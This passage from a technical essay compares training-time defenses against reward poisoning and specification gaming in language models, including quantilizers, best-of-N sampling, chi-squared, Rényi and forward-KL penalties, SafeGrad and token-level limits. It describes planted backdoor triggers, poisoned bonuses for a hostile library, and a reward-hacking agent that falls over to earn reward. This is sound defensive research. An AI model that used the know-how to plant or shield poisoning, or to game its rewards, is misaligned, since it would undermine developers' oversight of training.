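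Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that this guarantee is the best available when the stated reward may overrate an action by any amount but can underrate it only by a limited amount. A bonus for B fits that description. If the errors run the other way, either plain imitation or plain maximization has the better guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three small control and game tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent exploited this by falling over. The quantilizers, which imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, beat the reward-maximizing agent on the true objective in all three tasks. But only the strictest quantilizer on the hopping task did clearly better than imitating all the demonstrations. On the other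 two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitating them all.

Unlike the KL penalty, a quantilizer ignores the size of the bonus, which is a weakness against poison. If every program passes the tests, a bonus of 0.001 is enough to rank all the programs with B above the rest. B then rises to its cap, from 1% to 10% or from 30% to 100%. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.05, the same bonus would barely raise B from either starting rate.

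The cap also limits honest learning. If the reference solves a task 1% of the time, the trained model can't solve it more than 10% of the time. The cap is even more restrictive for long reasoning. The model in the earlier example drifts 80 nats over 4,000 tokens, so its average log-ratio is 80, while the cap allows 2.3. Applying the cap to each step separately gives more room but loses the guarantee, since twenty steps that each become ten times likelier produce a ratio of 10²⁰. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

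The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that quantilizing a generative model is probably uncompetitive with training a bigger one, because it adds few bits of optimization and takes a lot of resources. A 0.1-quantilizer adds 3.3 bits, and each further bit doubles the bound on harm. A comment on Forethought's newsletter calls how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

Best-of-N sampling is a practical approximation. The system draws N answers from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward, so no answer becomes more than N times as likely. With N = 10 and a poisoned reward that always scores B highest, a 1% behavior reaches 9.6%, a 30% behavior reaches 97%, and a one-in-a-million behavior reaches one in 100,000. If the system does this when answering users instead of during training, the cap also holds on prompts with an untested trigger, because every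 answer comes from the reference. The system must then generate N answers for each one it uses. The loss in quality may be small, since *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-N comes close to the theoretical limit of alignment while GRPO and PPO fall short.

### Penalties that grow faster with the ratio

A penalty is easier to add to existing training code than a hard cap, and the chi-squared divergence can replace KL as the penalty. KL takes the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's and averages its logarithm over the policy's outputs, while the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, minus 1. An output that is 10,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model therefore counts 9.2 toward the KL and 9,999 toward the chi-squared divergence each time the policy produces it.

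Rényi divergences have an adjustable order. Order 1 is the KL, order 2 is ln(1 + chi-squared), and as the order increases, the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio, which is what a cap limits. The table gives the smallest distance, on a single prompt, for several changes in B's share. It also includes the forward KL, which averages over the reference's outputs.

| Change in B's share | KL | Rényi, order 2 | Chi-squared | Forward KL |
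|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 90% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 1% to 90% | 3.8 | 4.4 | 80 | 2.2 |
| One in a million to 90% | 12.1 | 13.6 | 810,000 | 2.3 |
| One in a million to 1% | 0.08 | 4.6 | 100 | 0.01 |

The penalty for making a common behavior universal is small under all of these measures. When a rare behavior becomes universal, the order-2 Rényi penalty is only slightly larger than the KL penalty. The big difference is in the last row, where the policy does something very unusual but only 1% of the time.

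That makes these penalties well suited to reward models that give a few strange outputs enormous scores. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, putting 0.001% of the probability on the most extreme outputs produced a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats, but the order-2 Rényi divergence is about 18 nats. Zhang and colleagues, who trained models on heavy-tailed rewards, prove that a fixed cap on Rényi divergence limits how much the average reward can rise. The proof assumes that the chance of a score above t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ. Many heavy tails meet this condition, but the 1/t³ tail in the earlier example falls too slowly.

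They also derive the best policy under a limit on Rényi divergence. At order 2, it multiplies each output's reference probability by how far its reward exceeds a threshold, and gives zero probability to outputs below the threshold. Outputs with equal rewards keep the same probability ratio as in the reference model, as they do under the KL penalty.

But the multiplier now rises linearly with the reward instead of exponentially, which makes a chi-squared penalty worse at limiting the effect of a small bonus. For example, the reference might solve one task 1% of the time and always solve a second, using B in 1% of its programs for the second. If each penalty is set so that a full point for passing raises the pass rate on the first task to 90%, a bonus of 0.1 for B raises its share on the second task to 2% under the KL penalty and 10% under the chi-squared penalty. If B starts at 30% instead,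 its share rises to 46% under KL and 100% under chi-squared.

Chi-squared also works poorly for long answers. It is always at least exp(KL) − 1, so if harmless changes in wording add up to 10 nats of KL over a whole program, the chi-squared divergence is already above 22,000. A chi-squared penalty on whole answers would therefore mostly punish style.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the best theoretical case for chi-squared. They assume that the reward used in training and the reward the designers really want have a correlation c across the reference's own outputs. With each gain measured in standard deviations under the reference, they prove that

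$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{c}\left(\text{measured gain} - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If the measured and true rewards have a correlation c of 0.9 under the reference model, and the chi-squared divergence is 1, the true reward must have improved once the measured reward has risen by more than 0.44 standard deviations. This bound holds whatever makes the two rewards differ, including poisoning. A bonus for something the reference almost never does hardly lowers c, and the policy can't do it often without a huge chi-squared divergence. But if the reference already uses a hostile library 30% of the time, c is low from the start and the guarantee is weak. A defender also can't measure c directly, because the true reward includes the behavior that no grader checks.

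They tested the idea, without an attacker, on language model training and on four simulated environments, with five random seeds each. For language models, a larger reward model served as the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty reached 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94, a gap smaller than the variation between the KL runs. So almost all the benefit came from using either penalty rather than none.

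The usual penalty compares the choices a model makes at each step, but small changes in choices can lead to very different situations. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference at each step produced glucose levels far outside the healthy range. They then penalized the divergence between the situations that the trained policy and the reference reach, which they estimated with a second network. This raised the true reward well above the reference's, while the penalty on choices didn't improve on the reference. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for models that use tools over many turns.

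### Keeping the reference's range of answers

The forward KL and its relatives address a different failure, in which training narrows the model to a few ways of answering. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, use them in training on verifiable rewards. Before training, the reference attempts every problem eight times. On problems it solves at least six times (seven for the stronger of their two main models), the policy learns only to stay close to the reference's correct answers. On all the other problems, the policy trains on the reward with no penalty. Because the reference's answers are saved beforehand, the trainer doesn't have to keep a second model in memory.

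They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write database queries in SQL. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, on the first try or in at least one of several tries. The last column shows the same models' results on mathematics, which was not part of their training.

| Training | SQL, one try | SQL, 16 tries | SQL from other domains, 16 tries | Mathematics, several tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
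| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Usual KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric compromise between the two directions of KL. Both it and the forward KL preserved the model's mathematical ability, while the usual KL did worse than no penalty. When the team trained on mathematics instead, Llama again lost fewer solutions with the new penalties, and a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Math 7B, solved 70 to 71% of problems within several tries, compared with 68% for the usual KL. The new penalties did not lower first-try accuracy on SQL. Extending the penalty to every problem preserved even more variety, but first-try accuracy fell below GRPO's.

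None of this measures safety, and by the library test these penalties limit drift only weakly. In the forward KL column of the earlier table, the penalty for raising B to 90% is about 2.3 nats even if the reference almost never used B. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, so at the weight of 0.2 in the last row of the SQL table, the penalty on a prompt can't exceed 0.14, however much the behavior changes. The division of the problems leaves another gap, because the penalty doesn't apply to the hard problems, where an attacker could poison the rewards.

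Preserving the reference's habits is a drawback if the reference is poisoned. If the reference uses B 90% of the time, cutting that to 1% gives a forward KL of 3.8 nats, compared with 2.2 nats for the usual reverse KL.

### Extra prompts chosen for the harm they would reveal

A penalty measured only on the training task can miss changes elsewhere, so one remedy is to measure it on other prompts as well. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *SafeGrad* for supervised fine-tuning on data that users supply. They mixed harmful examples into 1,000 training examples and added a forward KL penalty toward the original model on 100 trusted safety prompts. They also removed any part of the update for the user's task that opposed the update for the safety prompts.

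After plain fine-tuning on data with 5 to 25% harmful examples, Gemma 3 4B gave unsafe answers to an average of 49% of harmful requests. With the defense, the average was 4%, and accuracy on the user's task fell by only 0.6 percentage points. Mixing safety examples into the data worked when 5% of the examples were harmful, but when 25% were, the model still gave unsafe answers to 37.5% of harmful requests.

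Ten safety prompts worked almost as well as 100 when the model had to match the reference's full probabilities. When the model only learned to reproduce refusals, 31.5% of its answers were still unsafe with ten prompts. The defense used nearly four times as much GPU memory-time as plain fine-tuning. Yi and colleagues didn't report results for the KL term without the change to the update, so the KL term's own contribution is unclear.

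Riché and colleagues' KL penalty on ordinary, unrelated conversations did poorly, perhaps because of the choice of prompts. SafeGrad's safety prompts were requests that would reveal the harm. For library B, the equivalent would be varied programming tasks. A KL penalty on those tasks could catch a preference that spreads beyond the poisoned prompts, but not a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the tasks. If the reference were poisoned, the penalty would also train the model to copy its answers in fine detail.

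### Limits on particular tokens

Averaging a penalty over a long answer hides a single changed line, so the penalty could instead concentrate on the tokens that matter. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports a test of a penalty that varies by position. The test builds on the finding that chat models' refusals depend largely on the first few tokens of the answer, so refusals should survive if fine-tuning can't change those tokens much.

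The method reduces a training token's weight as the policy makes the token more likely than the original model did. If the token has become ρ times as likely, its weight is 2/(1 + ρ^β), where β sets the strength of the reduction at that position. For the second to fifth tokens, β is 2, so a token that has become ten times as likely keeps 2% of its weight. This works like a soft version of the ratio cap. From the sixth token on, β is 0.1, and the same token keeps 89%.

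To plant a backdoor, the experiment's training data included 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 harmful requests with a trigger and harmful answers. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B complied with 90.9% of triggered harmful requests, and Gemma 7B with 82.3%. With the penalty on early tokens, the rates were 10.9% and 1.9%. The penalty reduced learning only slightly on most tasks. The largest drop was in Llama's score on grade-school math, from 41.7% to 37.4%, while Gemma lost nothing.

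This is good evidence that a well-placed limit can stop a trigger-bound behavior. It worked because the harmful behavior appeared in the first few words. But an import line may come after the fifth token, and a switch from A to B need not change anything before it. The soft cap is also weaker for common behavior, since a token whose probability has risen from 30% to 90% still keeps 20% of its weight under the strict setting.

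Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, choose the tokens to penalize by identity rather than position. They found that a KL penalty over all tokens was either too weak to preserve refusals or so strong that it blocked the user's task. They therefore compared an aligned model with its base version on harmful questions and listed the 50 tokens whose probability alignment had raised most, including "I", "cannot" and "provide". Making these tokens more likely in the base model cut the success rate of harmful prompts from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same with random tokens had no such effect.

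During fine-tuning, they applied the KL penalty only to those tokens. On data with up to 10% harmful examples, the models complied with 6 to 9% of the harmful requests in one test and 14 to 30% in another, with task accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. They also had to correct the reference, because the frozen model becomes less likely to refuse once it has processed the start of a harmful answer in a training example. To do this, they mixed in the predictions it makes without the user's prompt.

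### A limit on one named feature

A developer who is worried about a particular feature could penalize it directly. The KL over whole programs is exactly the sum of two parts, the KL of the library choice and the average KL within each library's programs. The developer can therefore keep a small β on everything and add an extra coefficient γ on the library choice alone. If the honest reward doesn't depend on the library, the odds rule becomes

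$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\exp\left(\frac{\delta}{\beta+\gamma}\right)$$

At β = 0.005, a bonus of 0.1 raises B from 1% to over 99.9%. Adding γ = 0.1 holds B to 2.6% without making it harder to learn to pass the tests. The calculation applies to each prompt, so it also covers training prompts with a trigger. The code could approximate the γ term by multiplying the log-ratio at the import line by a larger coefficient.

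This has not been tested in reinforcement learning, and neither has a limit on each prompt's KL. The nearest tests of both are the two supervised experiments on tokens. A per-prompt limit would have to be loose enough to allow legitimate changes in long answers, and a limit of 2 nats would still let B rise from 1% to 58%. Two other ways to target the penalty have had some testing: Yanagisawa and colleagues' early-weighted schedule and UK AISI's penalty on the final program alone.

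Measuring the feature without penalizing it takes fewer resources. The developer samples programs from both models on the same prompts and compares the rates. In 100 programs from each, a rise from 1% to 10% would mean about ten uses of B instead of one. The comparison works only for features someone has thought to count, and on prompts where they appear. If the reference itself is poisoned, the two rates will match and the comparison will miss the poisoning.
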